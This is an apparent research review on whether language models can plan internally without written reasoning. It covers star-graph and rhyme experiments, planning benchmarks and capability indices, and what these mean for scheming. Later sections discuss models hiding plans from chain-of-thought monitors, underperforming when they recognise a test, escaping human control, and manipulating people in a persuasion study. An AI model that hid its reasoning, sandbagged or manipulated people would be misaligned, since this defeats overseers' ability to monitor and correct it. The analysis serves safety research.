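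The ceilings are also less exact than they appear in the table. At five steps, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on graphs with four or five branches but no better than guessing on those with two or three, even though the graphs with fewer branches are smaller. Whether a model learns the method in training evidently depends partly on luck, and more runs or more data might add a step. GPT-4o, for example, had only 100 training graphs. Still, no plausible correction would bring the ceilings near the hundreds of steps in the plans that the best models write out.

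### Discovering a method and carrying it out

The task is easy for a model that can write out its steps. Xu and colleagues trained the language models to write the path backwards from the target. After about 20 training updates, the models solved graphs with branches of 20 nodes, the longest tried, almost perfectly.

A model might fail at six steps without writing out its reasoning because it can't find a method in training, or because it can't carry the method out in one forward pass. The researchers could tell these two causes apart. Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but the best models trained on five-step problems could also solve some problems of up to eight steps. Those models could therefore carry out a method at lengths where direct training had failed to teach it.

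The course of training fits this explanation. Models first learned to guess among the centre's neighbours. Then they either learned the whole method quite suddenly or began to memorise the training graphs. When the tiny transformer trained successfully on graphs with more than two branches, its attention, the mechanism that draws information from other parts of the text, followed the links back from the target.

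Execution also has a limit. When the fine-tuned models failed on longer branches, they often named a node that was on the right branch but too far out, as if they had run out of steps. Qwen 2.5-7B made this error in 95% of its failures.

Other studies had reached very different conclusions about latent planning, mostly because they trained their models differently. The star-graph task comes from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), where models had to write the whole path from the centre outwards and failed completely. During training, a model sees the correct path up to the node it has to predict, so it can get every node after the first by following the link from the previous one. It learns this shortcut instead of learning to plan. Asking for only the first node, as Xu and colleagues did, removes the shortcut. Another remedy is to train the model to predict two tokens at once.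 *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that small transformers trained this way learned to work backwards from the target.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from training on a mixture of easy and hard cases. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), a six-layer transformer was trained on 883 million graphs, with equal shares of every search depth up to 20. It searched new graphs almost perfectly. It had learned to record, for every node at once, which other nodes are reachable from it. If layer three has recorded that node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, layer four can add that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers can find paths much longer than six steps.

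This shows that the transformer architecture does not rule out deep latent planning, but the result has limits. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither bigger models nor written steps solved that problem. Each token could also draw on the whole input, whereas a token in an ordinary language model can draw only on earlier ones.

Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that small open models reached 15 to 31 internal steps on the star-graph task when training gave them a signal for each step.

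The low ceiling therefore applies to methods that a model has to discover from final answers alone. Real training is less strict, because ordinary text contains easy problems as well as hard ones. But GPT-5.4, which had such training, still managed only five steps without examples. Ordinary training apparently hasn't taught models deep latent search on this task, though more deliberate training can.

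### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The other paper looks for latent planning in ordinary writing. A model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, so it must settle on the noun before the article. But neither the correct article nor signs of the upcoming word in the model's activations prove planning. For example, a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future words without planning any of them.

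*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore defines planning causally, with two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (*forward planning*). The same representation must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one (*backward planning*). In the accountant example, the representation of "accountant" must be part of why the model writes "an".

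Qwen3 models completed prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, also wrote "a" every time "an" was correct. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got "an" right some of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80% of cases.

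To look for the cause, the researchers broke the models' activations down into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Then they intervened:

1. They found the features that stood for the planned noun, such as "accountant", just before the model chose the article.
2. Where the model had correctly written "an", they switched those features off. "An" became less likely.
3. Where the model had wrongly written "a", they made the features five times as strong. "An" became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion models. Strengthening random features didn't help.
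4. They strengthened the features again but stopped them from affecting any other features. Most of the benefit disappeared.

Step 4 rules out the simple explanation that "accountant" pushes the model towards "an" only because the two words often occur together. Much of the effect goes through other features that represent the choice of article. A similar test with "is" and "are" gave similar results. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left, but tended to write "there are 1".

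Rhymes require planning further ahead. The researchers gave each model 985 first lines to complete as couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. To test for planning, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models then often ended the line on the new sound, with an exact rhyme about 40% of the time, so they were planning forwards.

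The models showed little backward planning. If a model had built the line to suit the new rhyme, the altered line should have made that rhyme easier to reach than the original line did, but it made no difference. The models mostly chose a rhyme near the end of the line. In a minority of couplets, the larger models prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". Anthropic researchers had earlier found longer-range planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, which built a whole line towards the word "rabbit".

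*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found little evidence that open models use a plan for the next line before they start writing it. In every size of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 up to 70 billion, information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break, but the models didn't use it there. They kept referring back to the last word of the previous line instead.

### Why one paper finds growth and the other a ceiling

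Both main papers find that latent planning grows with model size, but over different ranges, so they can seem to disagree. Hanna and Ameisen studied plans that reach one or two words ahead, such as choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next, in grammar that models meet constantly in training. Small models couldn't do this, but a 14-billion-parameter model could. Xu and colleagues started with a task that already needs several steps in a row, and found that a huge increase in size added only a few more steps, to a ceiling well above what Hanna and Ameisen's task requires.

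Both papers also connect latent planning to what training rewards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn each kind of planning separately, starting with common patterns because those reduce their errors most. A model that can plan ahead to choose between "a" and "an" may thus be unable to plan a rhyme. They add that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because it always supplies the correct earlier words. Reinforcement learning might add pressure, since the model has to continue from its own bad choices. This possibility matters because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but neither paper tests it.

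A limit of about seven steps without written reasoning is reassuring only about long-term scheming. Present models would probably have to write out much of a long plan to escape human control. But a model might not need to write down a thought as short as "if I behave badly now, they will retrain me", although each step of it is harder than looking up a link in a list.

The single-number test may also underestimate how much planning a model could hide, because real answers run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. A model could spread its planning over many forward passes while writing harmless text, much as the maze-solving models produced good plans after writing records of other mazes.

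### From formal planning to scheming

Benchmarks such as PlanBench test only part of the planning that scheming would require, because they state every fact and rule and include no opponent. A model that makes an error on these benchmarks only loses a mark, but a schemer would have to keep a plan going over a long period in which one visible mistake could end the plan.

There are still good reasons to expect some transfer. DeepSeek R1 did well on PlanBench even though its listed training questions had no planning category, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well even in disguised domains that it didn't recognise. The habits that probably helped them, such as tracking a changing situation and checking each step, would also be useful in a dishonest plan.

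But a high score can also reflect knowledge of particular domains. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 solved problems from ten competition domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains and for none in two domains it hadn't seen. This is a clear reason for caution about fine-tuned models, but much weaker evidence about Gemini or R1, which are far larger and were trained differently.

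The best evidence on planning that takes into account what others know and want is mixed. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and human volunteers play a persuasion game. A target must choose among three policy proposals but lacks four of the nine facts about their effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to pick a particular proposal. The target will pick it after learning two specific facts, but will pick a different one after learning all of them. The persuader therefore has to work out which facts to reveal and which to withhold.

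In the first experiment, the target was a program that chose strictly by its assigned preferences and answered questions truthfully. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in one version and had to ask about them in the other.

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and wishes shown | Target's knowledge and wishes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Human volunteers | 22% | 29% |

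Revealing facts at random would succeed about 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out the target's state of mind. In that version, it asked fewer questions than the volunteers did (4.7 a game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). When o3 could see the target's state of mind, the task was close to a formal planning problem, and it easily beat the volunteers.

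o3 was good at using facts it had been given but bad at discovering them, which planning benchmarks don't test. Moore and colleagues warn that the cause could be something other than a poor grasp of minds, such as weak multi-step planning or an awkward fit with a target that volunteers nothing. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may also do better.

In later experiments, people played the target. When they were assigned preferences, o3 succeeded in 51% of the hidden games and human persuaders in 34%. With fewer than 50 games each, that difference could be chance, but o3 was clearly no longer failing. It also did better than human persuaders when the targets kept their own opinions. People respond to rhetoric and volunteer information, so o3 could succeed without the careful planning needed to persuade the program. A model that is bad at planning around what others think could therefore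 still manipulate people.

Evidence about planning under uncertainty is thinner. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models look for a coin in a nine-room building without a map. In some prompts they told the model to rely only on what it had observed, and in others to assume whatever it didn't know and plan the whole route. The two approaches solved about the same number of problems. Relying on observations led to far fewer failed moves, while planning the whole route took about 40% fewer requests to the model when the prompt included statistics on the layout, for example that one room is west of another 83% of the time.

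The researchers conclude that models treat such probabilities nearly as facts. Their evidence is weak, because the models that did so were following an instruction to fill in every missing fact. Those models also relied more on the higher probabilities, which is sensible. A more important difference between this game and scheming is the consequences of errors. After a failed move in the game reveals a wall, the model can try again, but a schemer that tries something its overseers are watching may not get another chance.

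Long tasks are another weak point in the comparison. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose one action at a time on tasks where some first steps look attractive but lead nowhere useful. The models often took those steps, even with full information, and rarely recovered. When the researchers forced a correct first step, these models did as well as ones that looked ahead. But the main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, and picked each action by its immediate appeal. A reasoning-trained model can consider later consequences in its chain of thought, so the result is poor evidence about today's best models.

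The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) states that leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, though it was published before most of that year's models. The report also notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A score measures ability only if the model is trying, and a scheming model that recognises a test might have reasons not to try, which is a problem planning researchers rarely have to consider.

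Direct evaluations of scheming-related reasoning don't yet fill the gap. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for strategic deception as "weakly plausible" and find no study whose results carry over well to real-world use.

On balance, formal planning is a reasonable measure of how well a model can order its actions once it knows the situation, but a poor measure of whether it can find out what it needs to know, handle people, or keep a plan secret. A model whose planning scores rise therefore faces one fewer obstacle to an ambitious scheme, though others may remain. A low score is only weak reassurance, because o3 could influence people without the kind of planning that the first experiment tested.

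### How long written reasoning stays useful

Written reasoning helps an overseer only if it is readable and *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. If so, monitoring should work best on long, difficult plans and worst on short ones that a model can make without writing out its reasoning.

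Even faithful written reasoning doesn't help if the monitor misunderstands it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and then to the monitor, with separate limits at each link. Testing one link provides no evidence about the others. For example, a monitor may catch every suspicious sentence and still miss a plan that the model never wrote down.

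Changes in design could also let models do more computation between one readable word and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring this by *opaque serial depth*, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that their version of this measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open-weight models.

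A different architecture could abruptly increase opaque serial depth. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines text over repeated passes instead of writing it one token at a time. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate states can't be interpreted, and 1.1 times if they can. These figures are upper bounds, and a model may learn to use very little of the depth its design allows. For example, the tiny transformer in the star-graph experiment gained nothing from having four times as many layers.

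Outsiders have little evidence about how faithful a new model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure them differently, so their models are hard to compare. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't systematically report such tests in its safety reports. The paper recommends comparing faithfulness scores before and after the later stages of training, which would show whether a developer's own methods had made the reasoning less faithful.

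## Does planning follow general capability indices?

A developer may want warning before its models can plan an ambitious scheme. Researchers have run planning tests on only some models, but general capability indices, which combine results from many benchmarks into a single number, cover nearly all the well-known ones. If planning ability rises with such an index, forecasters can extrapolate the index to estimate future planning ability. Otherwise, they have to test planning directly, and a large improvement may surprise them.

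### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. Two models from different years may also have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results let us compare A with C. Epoch AI applies this method to new results as they appear and calls the outcome the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

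The index gives each model one number, its capability C. It gives each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues applied the same function to single questions in their analysis of ACPBench Hard, while the index applies it to whole benchmarks. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

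Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model must gain about 13 index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a programming test, has a slope of 0.08, and the same rise takes about 35 points. Ho and colleagues attribute the slope to how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can solve one can probably solve most of them, and the slope is steep.

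A program chooses all these numbers together to fit the known scores as well as possible. It doesn't use the models' release dates, sizes or training compute. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's value can change even if its own results haven't, because every new result affects the whole fit. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 in Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, but 153.1 in the data of 1 September 2026. All index values below come from the September data, which Epoch AI published with its latest analysis of the trend.

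The 38 benchmarks in the original paper cover mathematics, science, programming, common sense, games and computer use, among other things, but they don't include PlanBench. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model. Claude models, for instance, scored above the fit's prediction on a programming benchmark and below it on one that uses images.

### Index values beside planning scores

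The table compares the index with zero-shot results on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems and with results on the 360 competition-level tasks from Corrêa and colleagues. A dash means the study has no score for that model. Brackets give 90% intervals for the index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they fix its scale.

| Model | Type | Index | Blocksworld (600) | Mystery (600) | Competition tasks (360) | Same tasks, obfuscated (360) |
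|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Chat | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 210 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Chat | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 356 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 126.9 (121.0–128.7) | 53 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 213 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chat | 129.0 (124.7–130.8) | 376 | 5 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 130.0 | 329 | 0 | – | – |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 135.8 (132.2–139.3) | 587 | 317 | – | – |
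| o1-mini | Reasoning | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | 340 | 115 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) | – | – | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 582 | 256 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | – | – | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 150.0 | – | – | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | – | – | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | – | – | 245 | 231 |

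R1 is the only model here with scores on both sets of problems. o1-preview and GPT-4.1 have no planning test in common, although they would be a natural comparison because they are less than two index points apart. The index lists several versions of some models. The R1 above is the original from January 2025, and the May 2025 version scores 142.0. The three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro range from 143.0 to 145.8, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores only 121.9.

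### Three explanations for the jump

One explanation is that planning ability depends on how developers train a model and hardly at all on its general capability. The best evidence is Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version of Blocksworld. From Gemini 1.0 Pro (116.9) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0), chat models gained 13 index points, but none solved even 1% of the problems zero-shot. Then o1-preview, less than six points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved more than half. A plausible reason is that a chat model can't take back an action once it has written it, and more knowledge doesn't change that. If this explanation is right, a chat model with an index of 150 would still be bad at planning.

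Another explanation gives training no special role. Planning follows general capability, but the tests have a steep threshold, so steady growth looks like a jump. A single S-shaped curve through Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview on Mystery Blocksworld has a difficulty of 135.6 and a slope of 0.72, more than three times that of ARC-AGI. This is what three benchmarks with that difficulty and different slopes would show:

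| Index | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.21 | Slope 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 32% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 130 | 39% | 24% | 2% |
| 134 | 47% | 42% | 24% |
| 138 | 55% | 62% | 85% |
| 142 | 62% | 79% | 99% |

The models improve by four points from each row to the next. On the steepest benchmark alone, this steady improvement would look like two generations of failure followed by sudden success.

A slope of 0.72 isn't absurd for PlanBench. Its problems all have three to five blocks, so they should become solvable at about the same time. Plans also count only if every action works. If a typical problem takes eight actions and errors are independent, a model that gets each action right 55% of the time solves 0.8% of problems, and one that gets each right 92% of the time solves just over half. The improvement from 55% to 92% is large, but it is not the appearance of an ability from nothing. (The assumption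 of independent errors fitted GPT-4's plain Blocksworld results poorly, so this is an illustration and not a measurement.)

Another possibility is that the new training raised both planning and the index. According to Epoch AI, the best chat models gained about 6 index points a year from GPT-4 onwards, while the best reasoning-trained models have gained about 14. When o1-preview came out in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning-trained models was already almost five points above the one for chat models.

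Pairs of closely related models show the effect of reasoning training more directly. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model with the same underlying network as R1, has an index of 133.1, while R1 has 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length has an index of 144.8, while the other has 139.0. Reasoning training thus seems to add about six points, as much as chat models gain in a year. On this view, planning and the index rose together because reasoning training improved both. A rise in the index from something else, such as better factual knowledge, might improve planning little.

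### Chat models against the index

The explanations differ in what they imply for chat models. If planning depends on general capability, chat models with higher index values should plan better, at least on plain Blocksworld, where they scored well above zero.

Planning scores are only weakly related to general capability indices. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini are within one index point of each other, but they solved 210, 356 and 53 plain problems. GPT-4o has a higher index than Claude 3 Opus but solved 143 fewer. Across the ten chat models with both an index value and a zero-shot score, the rank correlation is 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Without Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is far behind on both measures, it falls to 0.35. Both figures exclude GPT-3.5 because it isn't clear which version the Arizona State group tested.

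Uncertainty in the index explains some of this. The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini overlap almost completely, so their true order is unknown. But uncertainty of a few points can't easily explain why one model solved nearly seven times as many problems as another. Plain Blocksworld scores also depend on the prompt and on how well a model's training covered blocks and stacks, neither of which the index measures. The disguised problems remove the familiar words, but the chat models' scores on them are too close to zero for a meaningful correlation with the index.

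### o1-mini and the threshold

o1-mini is a difficult case for anyone who expects planning to follow the index. It is ten points above Claude 3 Opus and almost eight above Llama 3.1 405B, yet it solved fewer plain problems than either and far more of the disguised ones. A single general ability would have to explain why the same lead in the index was worth nothing on one version and so much on the other. The type of training explains this better, since reasoning should help most when a model can't rely on familiar words.

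The threshold explanation makes a more exact prediction on Mystery Blocksworld. The curve through Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview implies that o1-mini should have solved 68% of the problems and R1 95%, but they solved 19% and 43%, respectively. Both did worse than o1-preview despite having a higher index.

This apparently decisive evidence depends heavily on o1-preview's index value, which is among the less certain ones. If the true value is 139.3, the top of its interval, the curve becomes less steep and predicts 24% for o1-mini and 58% for R1, both tolerable predictions. PlanBench results alone therefore can't rule out a threshold. The gentler curve implies that GPT-4.1 should solve about a third of the Mystery problems, which would be easy to test.

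### GPT-4.1 against DeepSeek R1

GPT-4.1 and R1 have similar scores on the index, but on the same competition-level tasks, R1 solved 157 and GPT-4.1 solved 20. R1 did better in all eight domains, from Spanner (38 tasks against 3) to Floortile (5 against 0). When names were obfuscated, R1 solved 93 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved none. The index gap is 2.2 points if Corrêa's group used the January version of R1, and 4.4 if they used the May version. The intervals for GPT-4.1 and the January version overlap, so the two may be equal in general capability.

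A threshold steep enough to separate two models this close overpredicts GPT-5's score. A curve through GPT-4.1 and the January R1 predicts that GPT-5, ten points further up, should solve all 360 tasks, but it solved 205. Even with the values most favourable to the threshold, which put GPT-4.1 at the bottom of its interval and the May R1 at the top of its own, the prediction is about 304.

The scores rise too steeply between GPT-4.1 and R1, and too slowly afterwards, to fit one curve. The simpler explanation is that the type of training made most of the difference. A capability threshold could also explain the pattern, since the tasks vary enormously in size and the easier ones might become solvable together, with the rest following much later. But a very large share of the tasks would then have to become solvable within a few index points, exactly where the comparison happens to switch from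 a chat model to a reasoning-trained one.

The comparison if anything favors GPT-4.1. R1's index already includes about six points from reasoning training, and without them R1 would be well behind GPT-4.1. This shows that reasoning training helped planning much more than it helped the average benchmark in the index. We can't tell from it which part of the training was responsible, and the two models differ in many other ways. One pair of models from different companies is also a small sample.

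### Reasoning-trained models compared with one another

Among reasoning-trained models, planning does follow the index. R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank in the same order on the competition tasks as on the index, whichever version of R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro we use. The order is the same when the names are obfuscated. If the two measures were unrelated, the chance of five models ranking in the same order on both would be 1 in 120.

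A straight line through these five models rises by six to eight tasks per index point. Extended down to GPT-4.1's index, the line predicts 110 to 130 solved tasks, again depending on the version of R1, but GPT-4.1 solved 20. The same index value therefore corresponds to different planning performance in the two kinds of model.

The agreement between planning and the index is limited evidence of a link between them. The five models rank in the same order by release date, so anything that improved steadily over 2025 would show the same pattern. Three of the models also belong to one family. The agreement holds for the total number of tasks solved but not for every domain. GPT-5 solved more tasks than Gemini 3 Pro in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban despite its lower index, and R1 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in Floortile, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner.

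An index value also describes a model at its best setting. Epoch AI's data list GPT-5, for example, at "high" reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 has an index of 156.5, but it solved only a third of the Mystery problems in a study that probably let it reason very little. GPT-5 mini, whose index is ten points lower, averaged 77% across four PlanBench sets. To predict planning performance from the index, one has to know how much the model will reason as well as how it was trained.

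### Which other skills rose

If reasoning training raised planning and the index together, it should also have improved other skills that resemble planning, and improved less similar skills by a smaller amount. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of difference with 23 tasks, most with 200 questions. The table shows seven of the tasks, with the models ordered by index.

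| Task | GPT-4o (129.4) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.8) | DeepSeek R1 (139.7) | o3-mini (141.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 11.0% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding a meeting time | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 68.5% |
| Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 5.5% | 9.5% | 46.5% | 73.0% |
| Logic puzzles with distracting clues | 32.0% | 44.5% | 8.0% | 67.5% |
| Judging causes | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
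| Choosing the funniest caption | 23.0% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 38.5% | 37.5% | 28.5% | 24.0% |

Kazemi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with o3-mini and found the largest gains in counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms. Gains were smallest in common sense, humour, sarcasm and causation, and some scores fell. The meeting-time task is the closest to planning because the model has to satisfy many constraints at once. o3-mini is 12 points above GPT-4o on the general capability index, but it scores 84 percentage points higher in counting and 14.5 lower in sarcasm.

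R1 is an important exception. It never found a correct meeting time, and it did worse than GPT-4o on the logic puzzles. Kazemi and colleagues report that scores below chance, such as R1's on the puzzles, mostly came from models running out of usable output before reaching an answer. The same may have happened with the meeting times. Either way, reasoning training doesn't guarantee success on a task that resembles planning.

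Increasing model size produced a similar but weaker pattern. From Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to the larger Flash, scores again rose most on tasks with many steps and least on humour, common sense and causation, although sarcasm improved by 10.5 points. The meeting-time task didn't improve. In the Bangla planning problems, turning on thinking also helped much more than using a larger model.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates two skills that a schemer would need: drawing conclusions from evidence and choosing which evidence to gather. In the experiment, the player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the odd one. The researchers compared each result with what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from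 the same presses, and with what it would have achieved by choosing better presses.

Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning cut the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose presses less well than people did. This resembles o3's performance in the persuasion game, where it used facts well but was bad at discovering them. Each model has only one index value, so the index can't show either difference.

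### An index that includes the change

The index is not an independent measure of the effect of reasoning training. Ho and colleagues say that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which such training targets. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures: the index, a mathematics score, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Separate trends for reasoning-trained and other models fitted these three best. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. However, it has only about a year of results from before reasoning-trained models, so a change would be hard to detect.

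Epoch AI also points out that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out their reasoning and used more computing power on each answer. The trend can't show how much each change contributed.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval ending in August 2024. This is weak evidence that the acceleration began before the new training, because the analysis required the slower and faster trend lines to meet. If the index jumped in September 2024 and then also grew faster, lines that have to meet will do so too early. Epoch AI's two newer trend lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, when no reasoning-trained model was on the list.

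Of the three explanations, the type of training best accounts for the gap between GPT-4.1 and R1 and for o1-mini's strength on disguised problems. A shared cause explains why planning and the index rose together and why some skills lagged. A threshold probably made the jump look sharper, because an invalid plan gets no credit however close it is, but it can't explain the jump alone.

### A forecast from August 2024

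Suppose a forecaster in August 2024 had today's index values for the models released by then and the PlanBench scores of chat models, but didn't know about o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with 130.0. A straight line through the five successive leaders since GPT-4 rises by only 2.3 points a year, while extrapolating from the rise between February and June 2024 alone gives 11 points a year. Epoch AI's later estimate for chat models, six points a year, is a reasonable compromise, though it uses some hindsight.

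At that rate, the best model in September 2024 would have had an index of 131.4, but o1-mini had 136.6. The forecaster would have expected a model at GPT-5's level in late 2027, more than two years after GPT-5 was released. Ho and colleagues ran a similar exercise with their original data and found that a forecast from September 2024 would have underestimated the following year only slightly, so the size of this error depends on the data and the method.

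The forecaster then has to convert the index into planning scores. For plain Blocksworld, a straight line fitted to the ten chat models rises 3.5 percentage points per index point. For Mystery Blocksworld, the scores are too close to zero to estimate a slope. A generous choice is to use ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and make the curve pass through Llama 3.1 405B, the best chat model.

| | Forecast from the expected index (131.4) | Forecast from o1-preview's actual index (135.8) | o1-preview's score |
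|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 54% | 70% | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 1.4% | 3.4% | 52.8% |

The forecast for plain Blocksworld is too low for o1-preview, but the chat models were scattered so widely around the line that a miss of this size isn't surprising. It is also too high for o1-mini, which solved 57%. The forecast for Mystery Blocksworld is badly wrong, because it puts a score of 50% in early 2028 and o1-preview passed that level within weeks.

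Knowing o1-preview's index in advance would have raised the forecast only from 1.4% to 3.4%. Most of the error comes from the assumed relationship between the index and planning. A much steeper slope would have given a more accurate forecast, but the chat models' scores gave no reason to assume one. Nearly every model had solved none of the problems, which is consistent with success being either close or many years away.

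The same difficulty applies to other abilities that scheming would need. If current models almost always fail a test of a dangerous ability, developers can't use an index to judge how close the next models are to passing it. Tests with partial credit or easier versions would be more informative. Developers should also repeat the tests whenever they change how they train models, even if the index has hardly moved, because the old relationship between the index and the test scores may no longer hold.

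A forecast based on a general index could be too low or too high. Abilities that a program can check, such as finding a workable sequence of steps, are easy to reward in training and may improve much faster than the index. Judging what to find out, or how a person will react, is harder to check, and the results on evidence-gathering and sarcasm suggest that such skills can lag while the index rises. It would have been wrong to expect those skills to jump as planning did with o1. Planning is also only one case, so it shows that a surprise of this size can happen but not how often.
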